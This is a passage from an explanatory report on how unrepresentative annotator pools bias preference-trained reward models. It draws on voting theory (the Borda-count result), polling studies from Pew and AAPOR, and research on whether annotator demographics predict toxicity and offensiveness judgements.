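*Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) describes ρ as the only one of the three factors that an analyst can control. Measuring ρ is harder, because that requires the true population figure. Elections provide that figure for votes, but nobody has counted which chatbot answers a country prefers. An annotator pool also has no single ρ, because the correlation depends on the question. A pool with too many high-trust people could be accurate about which of two poems the population prefers but badly wrong about how much medical caution it wants. So matching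 the pool to the population on a few characteristics doesn't establish that it is representative for every request.

### When a correction makes the estimate worse

Weighting on only some of the relevant variables can move the estimate further from the truth. Two skews can cancel each other out, and correcting only one leaves the full effect of the other in the estimate.

Suppose half of the population is older, half has high trust, and age and trust are unrelated. Support for the cautious answer starts at 50%. Being older or having high trust each adds ten points, and being younger or having low trust each subtracts ten. The annotator pool is 75% younger and 75% high-trust, and age and trust are unrelated there too.

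| Group | Support for the cautious answer | Share of population | Share of pool | Share after weighting on age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, high trust | 70% | 25% | 18.75% | 37.5% |
| Older, low trust | 50% | 25% | 6.25% | 12.5% |
| Younger, high trust | 50% | 25% | 56.25% | 37.5% |
| Younger, low trust | 30% | 25% | 18.75% | 12.5% |
| Overall support | | 50% | 50% | 55% |

The surplus of younger people lowers the pool's support by five points, and the surplus of high-trust people raises it by five. These errors cancel, so the unweighted estimate is correct even though the pool doesn't match the population on either variable. Weighting on age removes only the first error, so the estimate rises from 50% to 55%.

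Training can turn those five points into a large change in behaviour. With the same penalty strength and starting point as in the earlier examples, the mathematically optimal model would give the cautious answer 50% of the time before the age weighting and 88% of the time after it.

In examples like this one, where the two biases add up, weighting on age increases the error whenever the biases have opposite signs and the age bias is less than twice the size of the trust bias. A developer who doesn't know that trust matters cannot check whether these conditions hold.

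This is a weak argument against weighting on age, because a reward model learns from thousands of requests and the skews won't cancel on all of them. On another request, younger people might be the ones who favour the cautious answer. The two biases would then add up, the unweighted estimate would be 60%, and weighting on age would improve it to 55%. If both kinds of request are equally common, the unweighted pool is wrong by zero points on half of them and ten on the other half, while the weighted pool is wrong by five on all of them. Weighting on age leaves the average size of the error unchanged but halves the average squared error, because it prevents the largest errors while adding some smaller ones.

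### Pool shares as vote shares

The examples so far have each compared two answers, but a reward model has to rank many possible answers to the same request. The annotators' characteristics are hidden context because the model never receives them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when there is hidden context, standard training ranks the answers by a voting rule called the Borda count.

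An answer's Borda count is its average win rate against the other answers. If 80% of annotators prefer answer A to B and 60% prefer A to C, A's Borda count is 70%. The theorem assumes that the developer has unlimited comparisons, draws the pairs uniformly at random, and can give every answer its own score. It also assumes that each annotator picks the answer they like better, or chooses at random if they like both equally. Under these conditions, one answer scores higher than another exactly when its Borda count is higher.

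The proof is short. The training loss is lowest when, for every answer, the average win rate that the scores predict equals the average win rate in the data. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts a higher win rate against every rival as an answer's score rises. So the answer with the higher average win rate must have the higher score. (A mild penalty on large scores, which developers may add to keep training stable, doesn't change the order.)

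Each win rate is an average over the people in the pool, so a group's share of the comparisons works like its share of the votes in an election. Suppose annotators now compare a cautious, a balanced and a blunt answer. High-trust people rank them in that order. Low-trust people put the balanced answer first, the blunt one second and the cautious one last. The Borda counts depend on how many of the annotators are high-trust:

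| Answer | 50% high-trust (population) | 60% high-trust | 80% high-trust (pool) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Balanced | 75% | 70% | 60% |
| Blunt | 25% | 20% | 10% |

The population's votes put the balanced answer first, and the pool's votes put the cautious one first. In the middle column, 60% of annotators prefer the cautious answer to the balanced one. Unlike a simple majority vote between the two, the rule still puts the balanced answer first, because nobody ranks it last. The cautious answer leads only when more than two thirds of the annotators are high-trust. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work that applies voting theory to language models, the Borda count rewards broad acceptability and lowers the rank of polarising answers.

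The shortcut for two groups still works when Borda counts replace support for one answer. High-trust people are overrepresented in the pool by 30 percentage points. The balanced answer's Borda count is 50% among them and 100% in the other group, so its overall count falls by 30% of that 50-point difference, or 15 points.

Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the theorem with artificial data in which each answer was a number between 0 and 1. Every annotator valued an answer below 0.8 at that number. Above 0.8, half of the annotators valued an answer at twice its number and the other half valued it at zero. These divisive answers had the highest average value, but their Borda counts were lower than those of the answers just below 0.8. The learned scores closely followed the Borda counts.

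The researchers also trained language-model reward models on Anthropic's early preference data. Annotators had been asked to choose the more helpful answer in about half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the rest, and this difference in instructions was the hidden context. The researchers tested the models on requests designed to trick a chatbot, each with one harmful reply and one safe one. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness judgements preferred the harmful reply for 52% of the requests, one trained only on the harmlessness judgements did so for 4%, and one trained on both did so for 25%. This intermediate result is what one would expect if comparisons act as votes, although the experiment did not test the effect of annotators' personal characteristics. As a remedy, the paper proposes a reward model that outputs a range of scores, which helps to detect hidden context.

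### Where the voting rule stops applying

DPO skips the reward model, but the same result holds at the mathematical optimum. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025), which also proves the Borda result, describes DPO as the same rule with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Halpern and colleagues show that, with this penalty, training multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that is larger for answers with higher Borda counts. An answer with a high count can still be rare if the starting model almost never gave it.

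The assumption about how developers choose pairs matters more. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the learned scores depend on which comparisons the dataset contains. In the general version of the theorem that Halpern and colleagues give, an answer's Borda count is its chance of beating a competitor drawn from the answers the developer sampled. Language models often produce several versions of the same reply, which makes that reply a more frequent competitor. If the developer adds a second, almost identical blunt answer to the example, the balanced answer gains another competitor that it always beats. The cautious answer then comes first only if high-trust people make up more than three quarters of the annotators, up from two thirds. Even a perfectly representative pool can therefore produce different rankings, depending on which answers it judges.

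Reward models calculate all scores with one shared set of parameters instead of giving each answer its own score, which lets them score answers that no annotator has seen. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple model of this kind can rank one answer below another even when every annotator prefers the lower-ranked answer. No choice of stratification variables could prevent that error, since every group agrees.

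Some developers also combine several judgements of each pair into a majority verdict before training. Answers then rank by how many rivals they beat, a method called the Copeland rule. A skew in the pool has no effect on a pair unless it pushes support across 50%, which reverses the verdict. In the trust example, if enough annotators judged the pair, the cautious answer would be recorded as the clear winner, even though a majority of the population prefers the direct one.

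Annotators may also vote tactically, a well-known weakness of the Borda count. With 60% high-trust annotators, the balanced answer wins if everyone is honest. If the high-trust annotators pretend to prefer the blunt answer to the balanced one, the balanced answer's count falls from 70% to 40%, and their favourite wins with 60%. Annotators paid by the item have little reason to do this, but an organised group of users giving feedback might.

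### Correct weights do not give the best average outcome

Weighting can give each group its proper share of the votes, but votes record only which answer people prefer. A developer may also care how much is at stake for each person. Economists measure this with utility, a number for how much someone benefits from an outcome. Ranking answers by average utility can give a very different order from the Borda count.

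Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Its developer asks customers which replies they find helpful. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for students from low-income families. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less often. This slightly improves the replies for most users, but some low-income students don't learn how they could pay for college.

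Suppose that 80% of the customers are high-income and lose 1 unit of utility when a reply mentions the grant, while the other 20% are low-income and gain 20 units. Mentioning the grant raises average utility by 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units, but 80% of the votes go against it. If 40% of all students are low-income and the developer weights the customers to match, the average benefit rises to 7.4 units, but 60% of the votes still go against it. The reward model therefore still learns to leave the grant out, even though the weights have corrected the vote shares.

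A better training method cannot solve this with the same data. If low-income students gained only 2 units instead of 20, every customer would make the same choices, but mentioning the grant would now lower the average utility of the original customers by 0.4 units. The data would be identical in both cases, so no method could determine from them which ranking is right. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons with hidden context, however many comparisons there are. Ordinary regression would recover the averages if people could report their utilities directly, but ratings would work only if a 7 meant the same thing to everyone.

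The two rankings do agree if, for example, people's departures from the average utility follow the same well-behaved distribution for every answer and are independent from one answer to the next. This might describe careless clicking reasonably well, but it poorly describes religious or political disagreement, where the same people tend to like one set of answers and dislike another, and some answers divide people much more than others.

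Real annotators' choices also reveal a little about how much they care, because people choose consistently when they have a strong preference and almost at random when they are nearly indifferent. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much this helps, assuming that each person's choices follow their own Bradley-Terry model. They measure a method's distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers.

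Utilities in their model run from 0 to 1, and a sharpness parameter q sets how reliably people choose the answer they value more. At q = 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99% of the time. If each person makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

(q/2) × (1 + e^(−q)) / (1 − e^(−q)),

or about 2.5 at q = 5. For any method, then, there is some population for which it delivers no more than about 40% of the best possible average utility. This holds even with unlimited comparisons from a perfectly representative pool.

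When Gölz and colleagues ignore the penalty that keeps the model near its starting point, the worst case for RLHF and DPO is at least about q when q is large, which is roughly twice the unavoidable minimum. With the penalty, the worst case can grow exponentially with q or have no upper limit, depending on how the developer draws the pairs. These figures describe the least favourable populations possible, not how much utility existing chatbots lose.

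Asking each annotator for more than one comparison could help. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under certain conditions on the form of people's preferences, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of people in a population and their proportions. A developer could then maximise average utility or give extra protection to the people who would lose most. These methods require a dataset that records which choices came from the same annotator, and some public preference datasets do not.

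Average utility may or may not be the right goal. Counting strong preferences more heavily would help the low-income students, but it would also give more influence to anyone with extreme views, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be quite dangerous. A developer who wants every person to count equally, however strongly they feel, may prefer the voting rule.

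## What has opinion polling learned about which variables matter?

Developers cannot calculate in advance which omitted variables will bias the result. Pollsters have had to learn from experience which ones do, and unlike developers, they can sometimes check their estimates against an election result or an official register.

### A test with known answers

In *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (2018), Mercer, Lau and Kennedy of Pew Research Center tested the choice of variables directly. They collected more than 30,000 interviews in June and July 2016 from people who had volunteered for online surveys. Three companies each supplied over 10,000 interviews, using the same questionnaire and demographic quotas. The questionnaire included 24 questions also asked in high-quality federal surveys, such as whether people smoke, own their home or voted in 2014. The federal figures,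 which are also estimates, served as benchmarks.

The researchers weighted the data on two sets of variables. The first contained age, sex, education, race and ethnicity, and region. The second added four political variables: party, ideology, voter registration and identification as an evangelical Christian. They applied each set using raking, propensity weighting, matching and four combinations of these methods. For matching, they drew 1,500 records at random from their synthetic population, paired each record with the most similar respondent and discarded the remaining respondents. They repeated all of this on random subsamples of 2,000 to 8,000 people.

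| Weighting | Average bias over 24 benchmarks (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 8.4 |
| Raking on demographics | 7.7 |
| Raking on demographics and political variables | 6.3 |
| Best result of any method, with both sets | 6.0 |

Across all the methods, adjusting for demographics removed just under one point of bias on average, and adding the political variables removed another 1.4. The complex methods never beat raking by more than 0.3 points. Even the best result left about 70% of the original bias. Mercer and colleagues attribute the remainder to differences between volunteers and the public that none of the nine variables captured.

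Larger samples made almost no difference to the bias. With raking on both sets of variables, it was 6.3 points at 2,000 interviews and at 8,000, while the average margin of error shrank from 1.8 points to 0.5.

Adding the extra variables never widened the average margin of error by more than 0.2 points, and for some methods it narrowed the margin. That weakens the usual argument for keeping the list of variables short, at least for samples of 2,000 or more. A pool of 100 annotators could accommodate four more variables much less easily.

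### Which questions improved, and which got worse

Bias varied widely by topic. It was largest on political engagement, such as voting or contacting an official, where it averaged 22.3 points. Weighting on demographics with the most elaborate method reduced this to 19.4, and adding the political variables reduced it to 10.6. Most of the gain probably came from weighting on voter registration. The samples had 19 points too many registered voters, and reducing their weight also reduced the share who said they had voted. The samples still overstated voting in 2014 by 17 points, perhaps partly because some people claim to have voted when they haven't.

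Results for questions about volunteering, neighbours and technology improved less. Results for questions about family and personal characteristics, such as household size or food allergies, barely changed whichever variables the researchers used.

Weighting made the estimates of personal finances less accurate, and adding the political variables made them slightly worse still. The volunteers were better educated than the public but also poorer. The share without a high school diploma was 8 points too low, and the share in households that had received food stamps was 13 points too high. These two skews had partly cancelled out. Weighting on education gave more influence to less educated respondents, who tend to be poorer, so the sample looked poorer still. The political variables also made the sample look poorer because they gave less weight to registered voters, who tend to be better off.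 The same thing happened in the earlier example of age and trust. Mercer and colleagues suggest adding a variable that measures people's economic situation more directly.

The study also asked for opinions, which are closer to what an annotator supplies. Weighting on demographics left the samples with 8 points too many Democrats and 4 points too many Republicans, almost the same as no weighting at all. Adding the political variables changed some answers much more than others:

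| Opinion | Raking on demographics | With political variables added |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law | 51% | 46% |
| Approves of President Obama | 56% | 52% |
| Would vote for Donald Trump (registered voters) | 43% | 47% |
| Supports legalising marijuana | 61% | 58% |
| Says immigrants strengthen the country | 51% | 50% |
| Says the economic system unfairly favours powerful interests | 72% | 72% |

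The survey showed majority support for the health law with some choices of weighting variables but not with others. The choice made no difference to the results on the economic system. No benchmark exists for opinions like these, so Mercer and colleagues could say only that the politically weighted figures for the president, the health law and the election were closer to those from polls that recruited people at random.

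### Do better methods matter at all?

According to the study's subtitle, the right variables make a big difference and complex methods do not. Gelman (2018), in *The most important aspect of a statistical analysis is not what you do…*, agreed with most of this but objected to the contrast. He argued that complex methods are useful because they let researchers adjust for more variables, and that the seven methods tested were poorly suited to this. Raking on each variable singly may miss important combinations, while raking on many combinations produces very noisy weights. Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) avoids much of this problem by sharing information between cells. Ideally, Gelman argued, researchers would include every relevant variable they could manage rather than try to pick the right ones.

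Mercer replied that MRP needs a separate model for each question, and a typical Pew survey has around 90 questions. Mercer also thought that many researchers had learned the wrong lesson from a well-known survey of Xbox users, which used MRP to correct a very unrepresentative sample. The method worked there because the researchers had powerful variables such as party, and knew how those variables were distributed in the population. In Pew's test, machine-learning methods that automatically search for combinations of variables did no better than raking when they had only demographics.

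So the two sides hardly disagree. No method, including MRP, can adjust for an attitude that nobody asked about. MRP may be more useful for an annotator pool with many recorded characteristics than for one with three.

### Why education mattered in 2016 but not in 2012

Omitting a variable can be harmless for years and then suddenly cause a large error. Pollsters have long known that people with more education are more likely to answer surveys. Whether this biases an election poll depends on how education relates to the vote.

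In the 2012 US presidential election, the least and most educated voters both strongly favoured Barack Obama, while those in between were about evenly split. A poll with too many postgraduates and too few people who had stopped at high school could therefore still be about right, because the two groups voted much alike. In 2016, support for Hillary Clinton rose fairly steadily with education, so postgraduates no longer voted like people who had stopped at high school.

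Suppose a poll's sample has ten percentage points too many postgraduates and ten too few voters with only a high school education. If 55% of each group supports the Democrat, this skew causes no error. If support is 60% among postgraduates and 45% in the other group, the same skew makes the poll overstate the Democrat's share by 1.5 points and the lead over the Republican by three.

*An Evaluation of 2016 Election Polls in the United States*, a review by Kennedy, Blumenthal and colleagues for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, shows the effect in two state polls. The University of New Hampshire's final poll, weighted by age, gender and region, put Hillary Clinton 11 points ahead in a state she won by 0.4. Adding education to the weights would have produced a tie. The poll's director explained that education had made no difference in earlier elections, when the poll had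 been consistently accurate. In Michigan, education weights would have cut her lead in a university poll from 17 points to 10. She lost the state by 0.2 points, so most of the error had other causes. One was timing, since most interviews took place before mid-October and many late deciders chose Trump.

Many pollsters had not weighted their results by education. Kennedy and colleagues looked at each firm's last poll before the election and found that only 18% of these polls in Michigan, 27% in Wisconsin and 33% in Pennsylvania weighted on education. They counted polls that didn't disclose their method as not weighting on it. Courtney Kennedy, who chaired the review, recalled in Pew Research Center's *Q&A* (2017) that many in the profession had assumed the practice was common.

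The evidence on education is weaker for online volunteer panels, which resemble annotator pools more than telephone polls do. Among five online pollsters that published late estimates for the same seven contests, the three that weighted on education were no more accurate than the two that didn't. The reviewers acknowledge that this comparison is crude, because the five firms differed in many other ways. They also replaced three levels of education with five in four national polls, which moved the estimates by less than 0.4 points on average and did not consistently improve them.

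### After pollsters fixed education

By 2020 most pollsters were adjusting for education. Of the 317 late state polls that disclosed their adjustments, 92% did so. Yet the national polls had their largest error in 40 years, overstating Joe Biden's lead over Donald Trump by 3.9 points on average. State polls overstated it by 4.3 points.

*Task Force on 2020 Pre-Election Polling* (Clinton, Agiesta and colleagues, 2022), another review commissioned by AAPOR, ruled out several explanations for the polling error. Late deciders had not favoured Trump. Among people who said they would vote, supporters of both candidates were equally likely to do so. Respondents probably weren't hiding their support for Trump from interviewers, since online polls had the same problem and polls of Senate and governors' races, where Trump wasn't a candidate, were even further off.

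Demographics did not explain the error either. When the reviewers reweighted some of the polls to match the actual 2020 result, the mix of ages, races and education levels hardly changed, but the share of Republicans rose and the share of Democrats fell. Weighting on party and on the 2016 vote was still not enough, because matching the 2020 result required respondents who had favoured Trump in 2016 by a much larger margin than the electorate had.

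One possible explanation is that the Republicans who answered polls differed from those who did not. Suppose 40% of voters are Republicans and 94% of them support Trump, but only 90% of the Republicans willing to answer a poll do. A poll with the right proportion of Republicans would still understate Trump's share by 1.6 points and overstate Biden's lead by 3.2. Weighting on party cannot remove this bias because it arises within a cell. Clinton and colleagues considered the explanation reasonable because trust in institutions and in polls had been falling, especially among Republicans, and Trump had told supporters that the polls were fake.

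They could not confirm it, because nobody knew how the people who refused to take part had voted. The errors could also have come from new voters, from the wrong number of Republicans in the samples, or from several causes at once. The review could show which variables had failed to correct the error but couldn't identify one that would have succeeded, even though the exact election result was known.

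### The dispute over recalled vote

Some pollsters responded by relying more heavily on recalled vote. They ask people how they voted in the previous election and weight the sample so that the answers match that election's result. Good Authority's *Pollsters are weighting surveys differently in 2024. Does it matter?* (2024) reported before that year's presidential election that the practice was spreading. In AAPOR's latest review, *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (Pasek, Mercer and colleagues, 2025), 32% of the firms that weighted their polls said they always used past vote, 42% said they sometimes did and 26% said they never did. By comparison, 92% said they always weighted on education.

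Recalled vote is useful for weighting because it predicts the next vote better than almost anything else, as most people support the same party again. In an experiment, Pasek and colleagues weighted the raw data from dozens of 2024 samples in the same way. Without weights, the samples overstated Kamala Harris's lead over Trump by 8.6 points on average. Demographic weights reduced this error to 5.5 points, and adding the 2020 vote reduced it to 3.4. The last figure comes from fewer samples, since some pollsters hadn't recorded the 2020 vote, but adding the variable removed about two points whether or not those pollsters' samples are included in the earlier average.

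Critics point out that people misremember or misreport how they voted, so the variable contains errors. They also note that the electorate changed between 2020 and 2024. Some people who sat out the earlier election voted in the later one, and they leaned Republican. Weights that force a sample to match the old electorate can miss these people and hide real changes of opinion. Mercer and colleagues gave a similar warning in 2018 about out-of-date figures for party support.

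Published results have not settled whether weighting on political variables makes polls more accurate. Good Morning America's *2024 polls were accurate but still underestimated Trump*, an early analysis, found lower errors among pollsters who relied heavily on political variables such as recalled vote. The later review found that the benefit varied from firm to firm and that some pollsters did as well without it. Firms that weighted on party had slightly smaller errors, but they also differed from the others in other ways. The review concluded that careful use of past vote can improve accuracy but is risky, because the benefit depends on having the right target, which nobody knows exactly until after the election.

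The 2024 polls were more accurate than those of 2020. The average error on the lead across all contests fell from 5.3 points to 3.3, though the polls still leaned towards the Democrats by 2.7 points. Polls of the same battleground state also agreed more closely. The reviewers found no sign that pollsters had copied one another, and attributed the agreement to similar methods, including political weighting. Such agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because polls with the same weights can share the same mistake.

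The polls disagreed widely about individual groups of voters. Some had Harris winning Hispanic voters by 25 points, while others had her behind. Errors within groups can cancel out in the national total, so a poll can get the election right and still misjudge the groups. In Republican-leaning counties, the polls also reached too few Republicans relative to Democrats, so a sample with the right number of people from each county could still lean too Democratic.

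### The vaccine surveys of 2021

Public health surveys provide a test outside politics. In 2021, US health authorities were counting COVID-19 vaccinations while several surveys were asking adults whether they had received one. Bradley and colleagues compared the two:

| Survey | Typical size | Variables used in weighting | Error in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | Age, gender, state and some other attributes of Facebook users | 17 points |
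| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | Age, sex, state, education, race and ethnicity, household size | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | Age, gender, education, race, region, city or rural area, income and, in about half of the waves, party | 4 points |

The largest survey did not weight by education or by race and ethnicity. Even after weighting, the share of people without a college degree was nearly 20 points too low, and the shares of Black and Asian adults were about half what they should have been. All three surveys found lower vaccination rates among people without a degree, so the omission explains part of the 17 points.

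Leaving education and race out of the weights can't explain all of the error. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse weighted on both and still overestimated vaccination by 14 percentage points. Neither of the big surveys weighted on party, which other research had linked both to vaccination and to willingness to answer surveys. Bradley and colleagues therefore consider this a possible cause, but they did not show that weighting on party would have fixed the estimates.

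Good recruitment seems to explain most of the small survey's success, so that success isn't clear evidence for weighting on party either. Ipsos had recruited its panel by post from a list of home addresses and supplied tablets to members without internet access. Its respondents matched the public on education before any weighting, and its weights reduced the effective sample size by less than a fifth, compared with more than three quarters in the Household Pulse. Good recruitment can also balance characteristics that nobody thought to measure.

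The big surveys were also unreliable for trends and comparisons. Their errors grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 and 14 points in May, so they exaggerated the pace of vaccination. In March, their rankings of the states by vaccination rate bore little resemblance to the official ranking.

### What carries over to annotators

The polling evidence applies most directly to who joins an annotator pool. Many annotators, like Pew's respondents, signed up online. Even with quotas on age, sex and education, Pew's respondents included too many partisans and too many people active in public life, and an annotator pool with the same quotas could easily have the same skew. Whether that skew changes a model depends on the request. Judging a reply on religion or abortion is probably more like giving an opinion on the health law than reporting household size, so political variables would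 matter more there than for a request to shorten an email. This is an inference from polls, since none of these studies involved judgements of chatbot answers.

Preference data covers far more questions than any poll. Pew's political variables improved estimates of voting but made estimates of income slightly worse, and a dataset with thousands of different requests probably contains both kinds of question. A fixed list of variables can also become outdated. If the link between education and the vote can change between two elections, the link between education and a preferred style of answer might change too, particularly as people get used to chatbots.

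Developers have an easier task than election pollsters in one respect, because they don't need to predict who will vote. If the target population is all adults, official statistics describe its age, sex and education well, as Kennedy and colleagues note about non-election polls.

But developers lack the main way pollsters learn which variables matter, which is comparing their estimates with election results. The New Hampshire pollsters discovered that education mattered because the result differed from their estimate by 11 points. If an annotator pool is 11 points wrong about which answer the public prefers, developers usually can't tell. They also have no equivalent of recalled vote. According to Pasek and colleagues, even ordinary opinion polls can't be tuned as finely as election polls because they lack such a closely related and well-measured variable.

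A developer could ask annotators some of the questions that federal surveys ask and compare the results, as Pew did. This would reveal some skews in the pool, but a close match on one question is little evidence of a close match on another. Before any weighting, Pew's samples were within two points of the federal benchmark on home ownership and 29 points away on volunteering.

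## Which characteristics of annotators predict their judgements?

Pollsters can check their stratification variables against election results. Developers can instead give the same item to many annotators and see whether different kinds of people judge it differently. If a characteristic has no bearing on judgements, they can safely leave it out.

Researchers have mostly studied this question by asking annotators whether a text is offensive or toxic, and much less often by asking them to choose between chatbot answers. The studies appear to disagree about whether demographic characteristics such as age, gender and race predict annotators' judgements at all.

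### Predicting one annotator at a time

The case against using demographics to predict judgements starts from the ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether knowing an annotator's group helps predict that person's judgements, using 111,780 judgements by 5,002 Americans of whether social-media comments were toxic.

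Their baseline was a neural network with a separate output layer for each annotator, which learned that person's habits from their other judgements. The researchers then added layers shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they assigned annotators to groups at random. In predicting women's judgements, the network scored 62.2 out of 100 without group layers, 62.3 with gender layers and 62.4 with random groups. The differences were not statistically significant for any characteristic.

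Demographics had little room to improve the predictions in this test, because the baseline already included a lot of information about each person. If you have seen someone judge 20 comments, learning that she is a woman adds little. Demographics are more likely to help when you haven't seen any of a person's earlier judgements.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) also tested predictions for annotators the model had not seen in training. They trained a version of Meta's Llama 3 on judgements from American annotators, 2,614 in all, who had rated how intimate, offensive, polite or positive texts were, or whether a chatbot conversation was safe. Some versions of the model saw only the text. Others also saw the annotator's age, gender, race and education, or an identification number, or both.

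For annotators who also appeared in the training data, demographics improved the predictions a little and the identification number improved them much more. Using both was no better than using the identification number alone. For new annotators, demographics made almost no difference.

The small gain for familiar annotators came mostly from people with unusual profiles. If a dataset has only one Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her as surely as an ID number would. For annotators who shared their profile with many others, demographics gave no consistent improvement. So the model had mainly learned to recognise individuals. Neither study tested politics or attitudes, so the results apply only to the kind of variable a census might record.

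### How much do demographics explain?

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, measured how much of the disagreement about each item demographics explain. They used three datasets that keep every annotator's judgement separate:

| Dataset | What annotators judged | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| DICES | Safety of conversations with chatbots | Varied by part; in one part, 104 Americans judged 350 conversations |
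| D3CODE | Toxicity of online comments | More than 4,300 people from 21 countries |
| POPQUORN | Offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments, plus three other tasks | For offensiveness, 262 people sampled to match the US on sex, age and race |

A single demographic characteristic explained at most 6.2% of the variation in judgements of the same item in D3CODE, 2.6% in POPQUORN and 1.7% in DICES. Two annotators from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups, while annotators overall agreed 63 to 71% of the time.

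Groups that account for only 6.2% of the variance in judgements can still differ widely. Suppose half of all annotators find an item offensive. If offensive is coded as 1 and not offensive as 0, the variance is 0.25. Now suppose the annotators come from two equal-sized groups, and 62.5% of one group and 37.5% of the other find the item offensive. Each group's share is 12.5 points from the average, so the variance between groups is 0.125², or roughly 0.016. That is about 6% of the total variance, even though the groups are 25 points apart.

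By the same reasoning, 1.7% corresponds to a gap of 13 points and 2.6% to a gap of 16. These figures are illustrative because real items rarely split evenly and most characteristics have more than two groups.

Explained variation is an even worse guide for small groups. If 5% of annotators differ from everyone else by 40 percentage points on an evenly split item, group membership explains only about 3% of the variation, because there are so few of them. A developer who ranked variables by this measure could easily drop a variable that identifies a small minority with very different views.

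### Splitting a judgement into three parts

Wang and colleagues argue that earlier studies found so little partly because they tried to predict individuals. They write each judgement as a sum:

judgement = baseline + demographic deviation + residual

The baseline is how a broad pool of annotators would judge the text. The demographic deviation is how far people with the annotator's characteristics differ from that baseline on average. The residual is the effect of everything else about the annotator and the moment, and it averages zero among people with the same characteristics.

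One post in D3CODE was aimed at Canadians, and 43% of its annotators found it offensive. Suppose that 55% of Canadians would, a deviation of 0.12. If 1 means offensive and 0 means not offensive, the judgement of a Canadian who finds the post offensive is 1 = 0.43 + 0.12 + 0.45, and that of a Canadian who doesn't is 0 = 0.43 + 0.12 − 0.55. The residual (0.45 or −0.55) is much larger in size than the deviation, so nationality is a poor guide to either person's judgement.

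The direction of the deviation can also vary by text. Annotators from Japan were generally less likely than others to call texts offensive, but Wang and colleagues describe a post on a historically sensitive topic that a Japanese annotator found offensive and most annotators didn't.

Averaging many judgements shrinks the residual but leaves the deviation intact. Take the two groups that were 25 points apart, and suppose that one makes up half of the population but 70% of the pool. By the shortcut for two groups, the pool's average is wrong by 20% of 25 points, or 5 points. Squaring that gives an error of 0.05² = 0.0025. The residual variance is about 0.23 for one person and 0.23/n for the average of n people:

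| Judgements averaged | Squared error from the 5-point shift | Residual variance | Shift's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0025 | 0.23 | About 1% |
| 100 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 | About half |
| 1,000 | 0.0025 | 0.00023 | About nine tenths |

So a characteristic can be almost useless for predicting one annotator's judgements and still be the main source of error in a pool's average. Reward models learn from thousands of comparisons, so they are much closer to the bottom of this table than to the top, at least when a group's deviation is similar across many related requests. The results of Orlikowski and colleagues don't contradict this arithmetic, because they noted in 2023 that they did not study combined judgements and could draw no conclusions about them.

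### Do the predictions improve in practice?

Wang and colleagues also had language models predict whether annotators would find a text offensive, with and without the annotators' demographics. They used nine models as they were, with instructions only, and trained four models on the task. Then they combined the predictions by demographic group and for all annotators together. The table compares models that saw only the text with models that also reasoned about how the annotator's background might affect the judgement:

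| Measure | Instructions only: text → with demographics | Trained: text → with demographics |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for individuals | 58.7% → 58.8% | 58.3% → 56.5% |
| Accuracy for groups | 63.0% → 63.9% | 63.1% → 62.8% |
| Accuracy for all annotators together | 67.3% → 69.0% | 68.4% → 68.6% |
| Squared error for groups | 0.263 → 0.235 | 0.198 → 0.181 |
| Squared error for all annotators together | 0.191 → 0.128 | 0.120 → 0.075 |

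Accuracy here gives equal weight to offensive and inoffensive cases, so guessing would score 50%. For groups and for all annotators together, it measures whether the model predicted the majority's judgement.

Demographics did not usefully improve predictions for individuals, but they reduced squared error most for the whole pool, as expected from the averaging argument. Some of that reduction is probably an artefact. A model given only the text will usually give the same yes-or-no answer for different annotators, so its average answer will tend to be close to 0 or 1. This produces a large squared error when real annotators are divided.

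The models also estimated directly what share of a broad public would find each text offensive, which gives a fairer comparison. Among the models with instructions only, including demographics lowered the squared error of this estimate from 0.065 to 0.050, partly because the models made fewer extreme guesses. Models that saw only the text put the share below 10% for 37% of items, compared with 26% for those that reasoned about demographics and a true figure of 17%. Giving a model an annotator's background seems to make it expect more disagreement in general, which helps but is only weak evidence of how much any particular group differs.

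The best models beat chance by less than four percentage points when predicting which groups would react unusually to which texts. The experiments therefore support the importance of demographics less strongly than the arithmetic does.

### Thirteen thousand judgements from 262 people

Two analyses of POPQUORN show that even large datasets can leave it unclear whether groups differ. Pei and Jurgens (2023), who created the dataset, found in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* that Black annotators rated the same comments 0.18 points more offensive on a five-point scale than Asian annotators did. Annotators aged 60 to 64 gave ratings 0.31 points higher than the youngest group did. Men's and women's ratings did not differ significantly.

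In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) repeated the analysis, changing it only to account for some individuals giving high ratings to everything and others giving low ones. All the significant demographic differences disappeared.

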